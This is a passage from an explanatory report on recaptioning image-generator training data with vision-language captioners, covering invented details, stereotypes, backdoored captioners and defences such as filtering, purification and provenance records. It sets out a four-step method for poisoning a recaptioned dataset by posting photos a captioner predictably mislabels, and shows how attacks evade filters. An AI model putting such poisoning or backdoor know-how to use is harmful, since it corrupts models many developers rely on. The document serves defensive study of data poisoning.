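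Scattered errors can also hurt an image generator. In *Moving Alphabet*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained text-to-video models on clips of coloured letters moving across a black background, and replaced some details in the captions with random wrong ones. Quality hardly changed with 1% of details wrong, but with 5% wrong, a score for how closely the letters matched the correct video fell from 12.4 to 6.6 decibels. With half wrong, the model drew the right colour only 21% of the time, although the right colour was still far more common in the captions than any single wrong one.

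This may be partly because CLIP only has to pick the most likely label, while a generator learns the whole range of things that appeared with a prompt. The 5% threshold may not apply to photographs, since the captions in this experiment gave exact positions and angles. The experiment also didn't test one error repeated many times.

### Invented objects

*Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured how often captions describe things that aren't in the image. GPT-4o split 1,000 captions from each of several datasets into separate visual details and judged whether the image showed each one. In Li and colleagues' dataset, Recap-DataComp-1B, 24.9% of the details were invented, and only 29.7% of the captions had no invented details.

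The Tencent researchers were promoting their own captioner. On the same images, it invented 5.6% of details, and 73.3% of its captions contained no invented details. The test may favour it, because they trained it using a critic that also splits captions into details and checks each one. Short captions are also more likely to be free of invented details. In CapsFusion, an older dataset, 14% of details were invented, but 72.3% of captions had no invented details because each caption had fewer than three details in total.

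Alt-text isn't necessarily more accurate than generated captions. In *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared the original web text for 1,000 pictures with captions from two open captioners. GPT-4o classified 18.8% of the objects named in the web text as absent from the pictures, compared with 17.0% and 19.7% for the captioners. But the generated captions named about three times as many objects, so they averaged roughly 1.1 to 1.3 absent objects each, compared with 0.4 for the web text.

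Yu and colleagues also found a possible reason why a captioner repeats the same error across images. Invented words were slightly more likely to be ones it would have predicted from the preceding text alone. After writing "a plate of food on a table", a captioner may add a fork that isn't in the picture because descriptions of meals often mention one, and it could do so for thousands of images.

Other parts of the pipeline can also add false objects to captions. *i1* (2026), which describes an open recipe for training image generators, notes that a captioner shown the whole picture may mention something that the developer later crops out. Cropping before captioning produced a better image generator.

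A model trained on invented details can learn to invent them. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues trained vision-language models on 20 million pairs from different sources, then checked the captions that those models wrote:

| Training captions | Captions with no invented detail | After a further round of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Alt-text | 68.4% | 39.3% |
| Recap-DataComp-1B | 33.8% | 43.6% |
| Tencent's captions | 73.9% | 71.9% |

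The first column suggests that the models inherited the captioner's tendencies, though the Recap-DataComp-1B model also trained on different images. The model trained on alt-text loses its advantage in the second column, perhaps because fine-tuning taught it to write longer descriptions. All three models had the same fine-tuning, so a developer can't count on a little of it to remove the problem, or on alt-text to avoid it.

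Captions that leave details out usually harm image generators less than captions that get details wrong. *Precision or Recall?* (2024) reports that the correctness of training captions had a larger effect than their completeness on how well images matched prompts, and Zheng and colleagues found the same for video.

### Missing names and uniform descriptions

Omissions, such as the Western Kingbird's missing name, can still do harm. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues tested their models on 1,197 pictures of subjects including landmarks, festivals and animals. The model trained on alt-text scored 36.8% on landmarks and 26.7% on festivals, while the one trained on Recap-DataComp-1B scored 26.6% and 10.2%. The two models were trained on different images, which could explain some of the gap.

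The model trained on Tencent's captions used the same images as the alt-text model and scored 45.3% and 28.7%. Tencent's captioner had learned from examples in which GPT-4o added names from the alt-text if the picture supported them. A captioner can therefore keep names, but this one learned to do so from examples whose names came from publishers' alt-text.

If every caption leaves out the same kind of detail, an image generator doesn't simply reproduce the natural mix. In another test, Zheng and colleagues removed all mention of colour from the captions. Each model then drifted towards certain colours, which differed between training runs. Removing the direction of movement did little harm, because the captions still gave the start and end positions. By the same reasoning, a captioner that calls every festival "a crowd in colourful clothes" could leave the generator defaulting to an arbitrary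 kind of festival.

Training on uniform captions can make a model's images less varied. Brack, Katakol and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model*, continued training Stable Diffusion 1.1 on the same 1 million images with different sets of captions. Long, detailed captions made the model follow prompts better, but short prompts such as "fog rolling into New York City" then produced similar images, and the model often produced plain grey backgrounds. Few of its training captions had left so much unspecified.

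Varying caption length at random reduced the problem without making the model worse at following prompts. Asking the captioner to write as a photographer, a poet, a child or one of 17 other characters produced more varied captions, but the model trained on them followed prompts much less well.

### Stereotypes about gender, race and culture

Generated captions can remove some of the prejudice in alt-text. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used classifiers to label the apparent gender and ethnicity of about 200 million people in the dataset's images. Among images whose alt-text contained any of 63 words related to crime, the share of men was 57% higher than in the whole dataset, the share of people who looked Black was 51% higher, and the share of people who looked Middle Eastern was about three times as high.

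Girrbach and colleagues had a captioner describe each person, marked with a red frame. The captions rarely used crime words and were positive overall, but a captioner can't correct a biased choice of pictures. When the researchers sorted the captions by topic, firearms and the military were among the topics most strongly linked to Middle Eastern men, and markets were among those linked to Southeast Asian women. Captions of whole scenes might differ, since these described one person at a time.

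A captioner can also introduce stereotypes of its own. *From Descriptive Richness to Bias* (Hirota, Hachiuma et al., 2024) compared three sets of AI-enriched captions for COCO photos with the short ones that people had written. The enriched captions gave the wrong gender 1.4–3.2% of the time, so the 2% in the doctors example is realistic. They also differed more in which objects they mentioned for men and for women. The chance that a human caption mentioned a given type of object differed by an average of 7 percentage points between pictures of men and pictures of women. In the most detailed enriched set, the difference was 25 points, and the captions were much more likely to mention a handbag if the picture showed a man. The comparison is with careful human captions, though, and alt-text might have done worse.

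Error rates for race can vary widely between groups. According to *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026), LLaVA gave the expected label for 89% of Black faces and 80% of white faces in a standard set of photos, but for only 8% of Southeast Asian faces. Qwen2.5-VL gave it for 36% of Southeast Asian faces. Showing LLaVA more of the background raised its accuracy on Latino faces from 24% to 52% but lowered it on white faces from 80% to 62%.

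A captioner that mentioned ethnicity could therefore mislabel most pictures of one group while getting most pictures of another right, as with the masked surgeons. But these figures are for recognising race from faces, and many ordinary captions don't mention race. People also disagree about such labels. In Girrbach and colleagues' study, two human annotators agreed with each other only slightly more than they agreed with the classifier.

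### Whether the bias reaches the downstream model

The gender balance of training data predicts much of a model's gender bias, but not all of it. Girrbach and colleagues measured how often more than 2,000 words for social roles each appeared in the alt-text of pictures of women and of men. These figures explained 60–70% of the variation between words in the gender bias of CLIP and Stable Diffusion. The result is a correlation based on alt-text, so it doesn't show what happens when a developer changes the captions.

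Brack and colleagues tested that directly with models trained on the same images but different captions. They generated 100 pictures for each of 150 occupations and compared the average share of men across the models.

| What they measured | Share male |
|---|---|
| Training images | 68% |
| Alt-text | 41% |
| Generated captions | 67–68% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 before the extra training | 52% |
| After training with alt-text | 62% |
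| After training with generated captions | 70% |

The generated captions described the images more accurately than the alt-text did, but training on them produced the most male-dominated output because most of the people in the training images were men. A developer who wants balanced output therefore needs more than accurate captions.

Factors other than the captions also affected the generated pictures. The alt-text mentioned men less often than women, but training on it still increased the share of men. For psychologists, men made up less than 30% of both the training images and the captions, but about 80% of the generated pictures. The researchers suspect that the dataset had too few psychologists to change the model's existing output.

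A captioner trained on these captions can also learn their errors. Hirota and colleagues fine-tuned the captioner BLIP on each set of captions. After training on the most detailed set, BLIP named an object that wasn't there in 21.5% of its captions, compared with 4.7% after training on human captions. The gap between how often it mentioned objects beside men and beside women averaged 30.5 points, compared with 7.8 after training on human captions.

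The researchers conclude that models amplify the bias in their training captions, but the evidence is weaker for captions that give the wrong gender. The rate of this error was 0.9 to 2.8 percentage points higher for models trained on the enriched captions than in the captions themselves. With human captions it rose by 3.1 points, from a starting rate that the researchers had defined as zero. BLIP's mistakes could explain much of the increase.

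### Choosing pictures that the captioner gets wrong

An attacker can predict the mistakes that a captioner repeats. In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) searched Re-LAION-5B for ordinary pictures that lead vision-language models to report an object that isn't there. They generated pictures for which a model answered yes to a question such as "Can you see a leopard in this image?" while a separate object detector found no leopard. They then looked for similar real pictures and kept groups that repeatedly caused the same error.

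Tests of three models on 380 types of object found more than 19,000 groups of images, 950,000 images in total, in which a model reported an object that wasn't there. PaliGemma, a Google model, reported leopards in photos of beads, perhaps because some beads have a leopard pattern. For the two LLaVA models, the errors didn't depend much on how the question was worded. They still answered yes about 80% of the time across 11 versions.

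An attacker could use the same method to poison a recaptioned dataset:

1. Run the captioner, or a similar public model, on ordinary photos and look for groups that it describes wrongly in a useful way.
2. Collect or take more photos like them.
3. Post them online with truthful alt-text.
4. Wait for the developer's captioner to write the false captions.

The attacker doesn't have to alter any pixels or tamper with the captioner, so a search for perturbations or backdoors would find nothing. The uploads could look just like a bead shop's catalogue.

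It is an inference that this would work, because Augustin and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions and did not train a downstream model on the results. A captioner is probably less likely to mention a leopard if nobody has asked about one. The errors also carried over unevenly to other models, with average rates from 11% for Llama 3.2 to 60% for one that used a CLIP encoder. If a captioner wrote the false caption for 19% of the photos, about the rate at which the errors carried over to Qwen2-VL, an attacker would need around 660 photos to get 125 poisons, which is still manageable.

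An attacker who relies on a captioner's existing errors is limited mainly in the choice of target. Such an attacker can only use confusions the captioner already has, while one who alters pixels can pick almost any pair of concepts. A developer can also train some of these confusions away. Fine-tuning PaliGemma on the pictures that had misled it raised its accuracy on a separate, hand-checked set from 56.4% to 68.0%.

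## What must be trusted after recaptioning and how to check it

An altered picture, a backdoor or an ordinary mistake can make the captioner write a false caption, which enters the dataset only because the developer trusts the captioner. Recaptioning replaces a little trust in each of millions of web authors with a lot of trust in one model and the organisations behind it. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how well the developer can check the model and how many other developers use it.

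### Who controls the captions

Full replacement takes the text away from web authors, but several new parties then have a say in it.

| Party | What it controls | Pictures it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Web author, before recaptioning | Alt-text and pixels | Its own |
| Web author, after full replacement | Pixels | Its own |
| Publisher of the captioner | The weights and the code that loads them | All |
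| Suppliers of the captioner's training data | What the captioner learned, including any backdoor | All that contain a trigger or an affected subject |
| Author of the prompt | What the captions mention or leave out | All |
| Hosting service, if there is one | Which version of the model runs and what text it returns | All |

Developers can write their own captioning prompt, but many probably use their software's default. Wu and colleagues, for most of their experiments, used the default from a popular captioning toolkit, which asks for a description in twenty words or less. Changing such a default would alter the captions of everyone who uses it.

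A downloaded captioner also brings a danger that alt-text doesn't. Guidance on AI supply chains from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), released jointly with agencies from seven other countries, warns that a saved model file can contain malicious code that runs when somebody loads it. Such files still get past the security checks on popular sharing sites. The guidance recommends file formats that store only the weights and can't run code. These formats rarely have a real drawback.

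### Many small risks or one large one

Suppose a scrape has pictures from 10 million web authors, and one author in a million wants to poison it. The chance that the scrape contains no attacker at all is

$$
(1-10^{-6})^{10^7}\approx e^{-10}\approx 0.005\%
$$

Poisoning takes so few images that a large group of alt-text authors almost certainly includes someone who could do it, so a developer who trains on alt-text should assume that some of it is hostile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that about ten of those authors are attackers and that the captioner has a 1% chance of being backdoored. Relying on the captioner then looks like the better choice. The attackers can still alter the pixels of their images, though that takes more skill than writing a false caption.

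A developer can also test a single captioner, compare it with earlier versions and repair it, which would be impossible with 10 million web authors. If the captioner labels surgeons as men, the developer can fix that and recaption the images. With a small captioner, this takes a few thousand chip-hours per billion images.

The counterargument is that a backdoored captioner that passes the check can write false text for any picture with the trigger, whoever posted it, whereas an attacker with a few web pages can spoil only a few concepts. Recaptioning the images corrects the dataset but not the models already trained on it, and the developer has to notice the fault first.

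Wu and colleagues point out that an attack on one captioner can affect every downstream model whose developer used it. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks and defences from the US standards agency NIST (2025), describes the same pattern more generally: a few large models support many applications, so a weakness in one model can affect all the applications that rely on it.

Suppose eight developers each face a 1% chance that their captioner is compromised.

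| | Eight separate captioners | One shared captioner |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of developers affected | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Chance that at least one is affected | 7.7% | 1% |
| Chance that all eight are affected | Practically zero | 1% |

Sharing a captioner doesn't change the average number of affected models, but it means they all fail together on rare occasions instead of separately and more often. That is worse for the public, because nobody then has an unaffected model to switch to or compare with. A shared captioner is also a more valuable target. But it gets more scrutiny, and eight small teams might each secure their own captioner less well, in which case 1% would be too low for the separate captioners.

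Different captioners can still fail on the same image. Several well-known ones use an image encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, so a picture altered to fool that encoder may fool them all. A developer who downloads a recaptioned dataset also depends on the captioner that wrote its captions, even though they didn't run it themselves.

### Compression and filters

Wu and colleagues tested several defences against pictures altered to make a captioner write a false caption. They captioned pictures from Photo-Concept-Bucket with CogVLM and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the captioned pictures. The test was hard for the defences because it used the four pairs of concepts that had been easiest to attack, but results from one captioner may not hold for others.

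The easiest defence is to alter each picture slightly before captioning it, which can disrupt the attacker's small, precise pixel changes. The developer then trains on the original picture with the new caption, so the training images lose no quality.

| Change before captioning | Pictures mislabelled | Poisoning success |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0% | 4% |
| Blur | 11% | 9% |
| Random noise | 26% | 58% |

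A clean model fails about 9% of the time by this measure, so no damage was visible after compression or blur. Noise stopped nearly three quarters of the false captions, but the attack still succeeded 58% of the time. If 26% of the false captions got through, about 32 of 125 poisons remained, which fits the earlier experiment in which 25 poisons per concept gave the same success rate.

Another option is to filter the finished pairs. The researchers set each of four filters so that it wrongly discarded 5% of clean pairs.

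| What the filter measures | Poisons removed |
|---|---|
| Picture quality | 6% |
| Caption quality | 1% |
| Training loss | 45% |
| Match between picture and caption | 100% |

The quality filters failed because the altered pictures looked fine, even with twice the usual limit on pixel changes, and the captions were fluent, although they described something else. The loss filter removes pairs on which the image generator has a high loss. This catches many poisons, but it also removes pictures of anything new, which a developer needs when updating a model.

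The filter that worked uses CLIP similarity, but it must not make the same mistakes as the captioner. If a developer captions with LLaVA and then filters with the CLIP model that supplied LLaVA's image encoder, a statue image altered so that LLaVA captions it as a cat will also match that caption in CLIP, and the filter will keep it. CogVLM's different encoder may partly explain the perfect score.

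At a 5% false-positive rate, even a filter that catches every poisoned pair would discard 50 million of 1 billion clean pairs to remove perhaps a few hundred poisoned ones. Recaptioning the flagged images with a different captioner would save most of them but require 50 million more captions.

Attackers who planned for compression and filtering brought mislabelling back up to 89% and cut the filter's detection rate to 6%. Both defences are still worth using, because they take few resources and many altered pictures will come from people who didn't plan for them, but a developer can't rely on them to stop a prepared attacker.

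One set of pictures, made to fool captioners the researchers couldn't inspect, resisted the defences without any such planning. Captioners still mislabelled them 77% of the time after JPEG compression, 83% after blurring and 70% after added noise, and the matching filter caught only 13%. A company that keeps its captioner private will mostly face pictures of this kind, so the good results for compression may not apply to it.

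### What is left after several partial defences

Developers often hope that several weak defences will add up to a strong one. Suppose an attacker publishes 125 altered pictures for one concept, the captioner mislabels 91% of them, and the loss filter removes 45% of the false pairs. The number left is

$$
125\times 0.91\times(1-0.45)\approx 63
$$

Removing half the poisons has barely weakened the attack, since 50 were enough for a success rate above 80% in the earlier tests.

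Adding the two quality filters would hardly help. If the filters' errors are independent, 58 poisons would remain, while the share of clean data lost would rise from 5% to 14%. The attacker could also get 125 poisons past the loss filter and into training by doubling the number of pictures published, to about 250.

Even 25 poisons succeeded more than half the time, and a filter would have to remove 78% of the false pairs to leave fewer than 25. Partial filters are more useful in a large training run, where the attacker may already have too few poisons.

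### Cleaning every picture with a diffusion model

A developer willing to use far more computation can try diffusion purification. It adds enough noise to a picture to drown out the attacker's changes, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. The result is a similar picture without the original fine detail. Unlike LightShed, which learns to recognise particular protection tools, purification doesn't need examples of the attack.

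Wu and colleagues ran a purifier called DiffPure on pictures that attackers had designed with defences that need less compute in mind, and mislabelling fell to 1.7%. But DiffPure also made the captions of ordinary pictures much worse, because it left the captioner less detail to describe. The captions' average CLIP similarity to the original pictures fell from 0.31 to 0.24. Developers commonly discard pairs with a similarity below 0.2, which would remove over a quarter of the dataset.

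The researchers also trained an image generator on clean pictures with captions written after purification. When prompted for two small birds on rocks by the sea, it produced a scene with no birds.

Purifying 50,000 images took more than 26 days on one graphics card, or about 45 seconds per image. At that speed, a billion images would take one card more than 1,400 years. A newer chip would be faster, and a purifier trained on web images might do less damage than this one, which the researchers used with its standard ImageNet model and settings. But purification is so slow that it seems realistic only for small datasets or for images that another check has already flagged.

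### Why choosing the best caption helped the attacker

To train its image generator SANA, Nvidia had several captioning models describe each image, then picked one caption at random, favouring those with higher CLIP similarity to the image. A temperature setting controls how strongly similarity affects the choice. Wu and colleagues copied this method using LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM, and tested the two temperature extremes against attackers who had planned for a filter that checks whether captions match their images.

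| How the developer picks among three captions | Pictures mislabelled | Poisoning success |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly at random | 38% | 60% |
| Always the best score | 99% | 84% |

The 38% is about what we would expect from choosing captions at random if the altered pictures fooled one captioner out of three. Choosing the caption with the best CLIP score selected the false one nearly every time, even though two true captions were available, because the attackers had made pictures that score well with the false caption. Choosing by score relies on true captions matching their pictures better than false ones.

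Poisoning success was lower than expected from a 99% mislabelling rate. The researchers think this is because picking the best score also improved the captions of the clean pictures, so those pictures competed better with the poisons.

A developer who uses several captioners can look for problems by comparing their captions for the same image. If one caption describes a cat and two describe a statue, something is wrong with the image or with a captioner, and the developer can leave the image and its captions out of the training data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre similarly recommends, for models in general, training or running several on the same problem and investigating when one gives very different results. It adds that this may take too many resources for lower-risk uses.

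How well this works depends on whether the captioners have different image encoders. CogVLM resisted the pictures made to fool unfamiliar captioners much better than the other two did, and Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because its encoder is newer and had different training from those the attack used. From the success rates alone (73% for LLaVA, 81% for BLIP-3 and 19% for CogVLM) it follows that:

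- LLaVA and BLIP-3 must both have been wrong on at least 54% of the pictures, so a majority vote among the three captioners would often choose the false caption.
- All three can have been wrong together on at most 19%, so keeping only pictures on which all three agree would leave no more than 24 false captions out of 125.

Requiring agreement is therefore much safer than voting, provided one captioner is really different from the others. But it could remove a lot of good data, because uncompromised captioners often mention different things. The test should remove an image only when its captions contradict each other about the main subject, and judging that takes another model.

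Comparing captioners on the whole dataset requires a second or third captioning run. Comparing them on a random 1% of the pictures would take far less compute and should reveal a widespread fault, such as a captioner that calls cats dogs. It wouldn't find a small attack, since a 1% sample contains only one or two of the attacker's 125 pictures.

### Checking the weights and where they came from

The simplest check on a captioner is to confirm that the downloaded file is the one its publisher released. The publisher posts a cryptographic hash or signs the file, and the developer checks the download against the hash or signature. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also recommends keeping a register of approved model versions and testing each new version before anyone uses it.

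Checking the hash catches a file that somebody altered after the publisher computed it, but not a backdoor that was already there. The guidance gives the same limit for data, where verification doesn't cover changes made before publication. A developer who uses a hosted captioner can't check a hash, because the weights stay with the service. The best substitute is to send the same few thousand test pictures at intervals and look for changes in the captions. That would reveal a replaced model, but not a new backdoor whose trigger is missing from the test pictures.

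In principle, a publisher could release the training data and instructions so that others can build the captioner and compare the result. The Australian guidance recommends such reproducible builds, but they are hard to achieve for trained models because training involves randomness. NIST cites this randomness in explaining why verification methods from other kinds of software don't transfer easily. NIST also calls designing models that withstand supply-chain poisoning an open problem.

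A developer who learns that a captioner's fine-tuning set came from a site where anyone can upload image-caption pairs has a reason to test the captioner harder or choose another. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the FBI and agencies in three other countries, tells organisations to ask model providers for assurances about their data and sources. It suggests requiring formal certification that the provider's systems are free from known compromised data. Certification won't rule out a careful attacker's data, because nobody will know that data is compromised. It would still stop a provider from knowingly passing on a bad dataset, and it gives the developer someone to hold responsible.

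This kind of information now has a standard form. In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the G7 countries and the European Commission published minimum elements for an AI software bill of materials, a list of everything a system is made from (G7, 2026). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, the elements fall into seven groups. One describes each model, including how its weights were produced, and another covers the identity and origin of datasets used at any point in the model's life. The guidance is voluntary and supplements ordinary software bills of materials, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026).

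Such a list could show anyone who recaptions that two captioners with different names have the same image encoder, or that a "new" captioner was trained on an older one's captions. A downstream model's list should also include the captioner, since it generated the training text. A list can't show whether any component has a backdoor, but if researchers find one later, developers can check whether they used that component.

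NIST is also drafting a profile that extends its general cybersecurity framework to AI. National Law Review reports that the draft adds the origin and integrity of data to the checks organisations should make on suppliers. The profile was still a preliminary draft when NIST held a workshop on it in January 2026, according to Megas, Cuthill and colleagues in *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*.

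### Testing for triggers

Testing works well for faults that ordinary pictures set off. If a captioner gets a share $s$ of the pictures of some subject wrong, the chance that it gets $n$ test pictures all right is

$$
(1-s)^n
$$

With $s=50\%$ and ten pictures, that is about 0.1%. Ten hand-checked pictures of each subject would therefore expose a captioner that suppresses cats or misnames them. Covering 10,000 subjects would take 100,000 pictures, many of which could come from existing labelled collections. The subjects need to be specific, because a test on "doctors" can miss a fault that appears only with doctors in surgical masks.

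Hidden triggers are much harder to detect, because a test picture without the trigger reveals nothing. A developer can paste common kinds of trigger, such as patches, stripes and faint overlays, onto test pictures and see whether the captions change more than they should. This takes little effort and would catch an attacker who copied a published trigger exactly, but it gives little evidence about whether an attacker has used a new pattern.

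Some methods search for the trigger instead. Trigger reconstruction looks for a small pattern that reliably makes a model give the same wrong answer whatever else is in the picture. Model inspection looks for signs of a backdoor inside the network. NIST warns that researchers designed most of these methods for older image classifiers and fixed-pattern triggers. One kind of inspection trains a separate detector, which first requires training thousands of example models.

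Captioners make the search even harder. A classifier has a fixed list of answers, so a developer can search for a trigger for each one, but a captioner can write any sentence. The programmable backdoor in Lin and colleagues' work has no single target caption to find. A more basic obstacle, according to research that NIST cites, is that a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data without some assumption about the attack. A model that always connects a certain stripe with bananas may have learned that link from an attacker or from a fruit company's packaging.

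A developer who has the captioner's trusted original weights can try to remove any backdoor without first searching for one, as Yang and colleagues did. Without those weights, it is safer to assume that the tests may have missed a backdoor. NIST advises treating models as untrusted components and designing the system so that a bad output does limited harm. For recaptioning, that means using something other than the captioner to check the captions.

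### Comparing the old caption with the new one

The original alt-text is one check on the generated captions, and the developer already has it. The developer can store the alt-text separately, train only on the generated captions, and investigate when the two disagree.

The best evidence that disagreement is a useful warning comes from *VDC* (Versatile Data Cleanser; Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which checks whether a picture fits its label by asking questions. For the label "airplane", a language model might write "Is the object in the image designed for flying in the air?" A vision-language model then answers that question and several others from the picture alone. If fewer than half the answers fit the label, the method removes the pair.

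The researchers tested it on three labelled datasets with six kinds of trigger, each planted with false labels.

| Dataset | Poisons detected | Clean pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures, 10 categories) | 99.9% | 2.8% |
| 100 ImageNet categories | 99.9% | 1.6% |
| 10 dog breeds | 98.7% | 4.1% |

On CIFAR-10, removing the flagged pictures cut the average attack success rate from 98% to 1.6%. The type of trigger made almost no difference, because the method checks for wrong labels, not triggers. Results for other detectors varied widely, and one caught all the poisoned pictures with one trigger but 4% with another. Dog breeds were harder, as one would expect when the wrong label is close to the right one.

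Web captions will be even harder to check. These datasets have one short label per picture, while alt-text may be a joke, a file name or an advertisement, and much of it will disagree with an accurate description of the picture. Even at the lowest false-alarm rate in the table, a billion pictures would produce about 15 million false alarms. The method also needs six to eight answers per picture, so running it on the whole dataset could take more computation than the captioning did.

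Zhu and colleagues assume that the label is suspect and the model that answers the questions is reliable. After recaptioning, either text could be wrong, so the developer has to interpret the combination. For a photo of a statue, the main possibilities are these:

| Alt-text | New caption | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "a cat" | A statue | False alt-text or a swapped picture, which recaptioning has corrected |
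| "bronze statue, town square" | A cat | An altered picture, a backdoor or a captioner's mistake |
| "IMG_2041" | A cat | The alt-text gives no evidence either way |
| "a cat" | A cat | No warning, although both texts are false |

The last row is the main weakness. An attacker who posts an altered picture of a statue also writes its alt-text, and can make it match the new caption. Comparing the two is therefore weak against adversarial mislabelling by a careful attacker. It works better against faults in the captioner, because those also affect pictures from honest publishers. If a backdoored captioner calls cats dogs, its captions will conflict with the alt-text on thousands of ordinary web pages.

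Clean-label poisons give no warning either, since both texts are true, and Zhu and colleagues say that their method doesn't suit such attacks.

Counting disagreements across the dataset would be more informative than examining them individually. Suppose 100,000 pictures have "statue" in their alt-text, and a clean captioner mistakes one in 100,000 statues for a cat. The developer would expect about one such mistake, so 125 of them would stand out even among millions of unrelated disagreements. The developer could then run a captioner with a different encoder on just those pictures, or have people look at them. Counting the cases by website would also show whether most came from a few sites.

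### Keeping a record of each change

These comparisons are possible only if the developer still has the originals. NSA and its partners recommend signing the original version of the data, having each person who changes it sign the new version, and keeping a signed log where people can add entries but can't secretly alter old ones. Recaptioning is such a change, and a useful log entry for it would include the picture's address and hash, the alt-text, the new caption, the prompt and the exact version of the captioner.

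With that record, a developer who finds a fault in one version of the captioner can identify every caption that version wrote and replace only those. NIST describes a technique called poison forensics, which traces a finished model's misbehaviour back to the training examples responsible. The developer could then use the record to find where those examples came from. A developer who had overwritten the alt-text could tell that a caption was false, but not whether the web author or the captioner had introduced the error.

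A signature proves who made a change and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the caption is true. The record for a backdoored captioner's output can have every hash correct and every step signed.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre also advises organisations to prefer real data over generated data, or give it more weight, because generation can introduce bias. Taken literally, this is advice against replacing every caption, and it agrees with the accuracy results for CLIP, which favour keeping some alt-text. But the real data here is alt-text written by strangers, who may have poisoned it. A developer worried about poisoning can keep the alt-text out of training but store it for comparison, which preserves some of its value as evidence.
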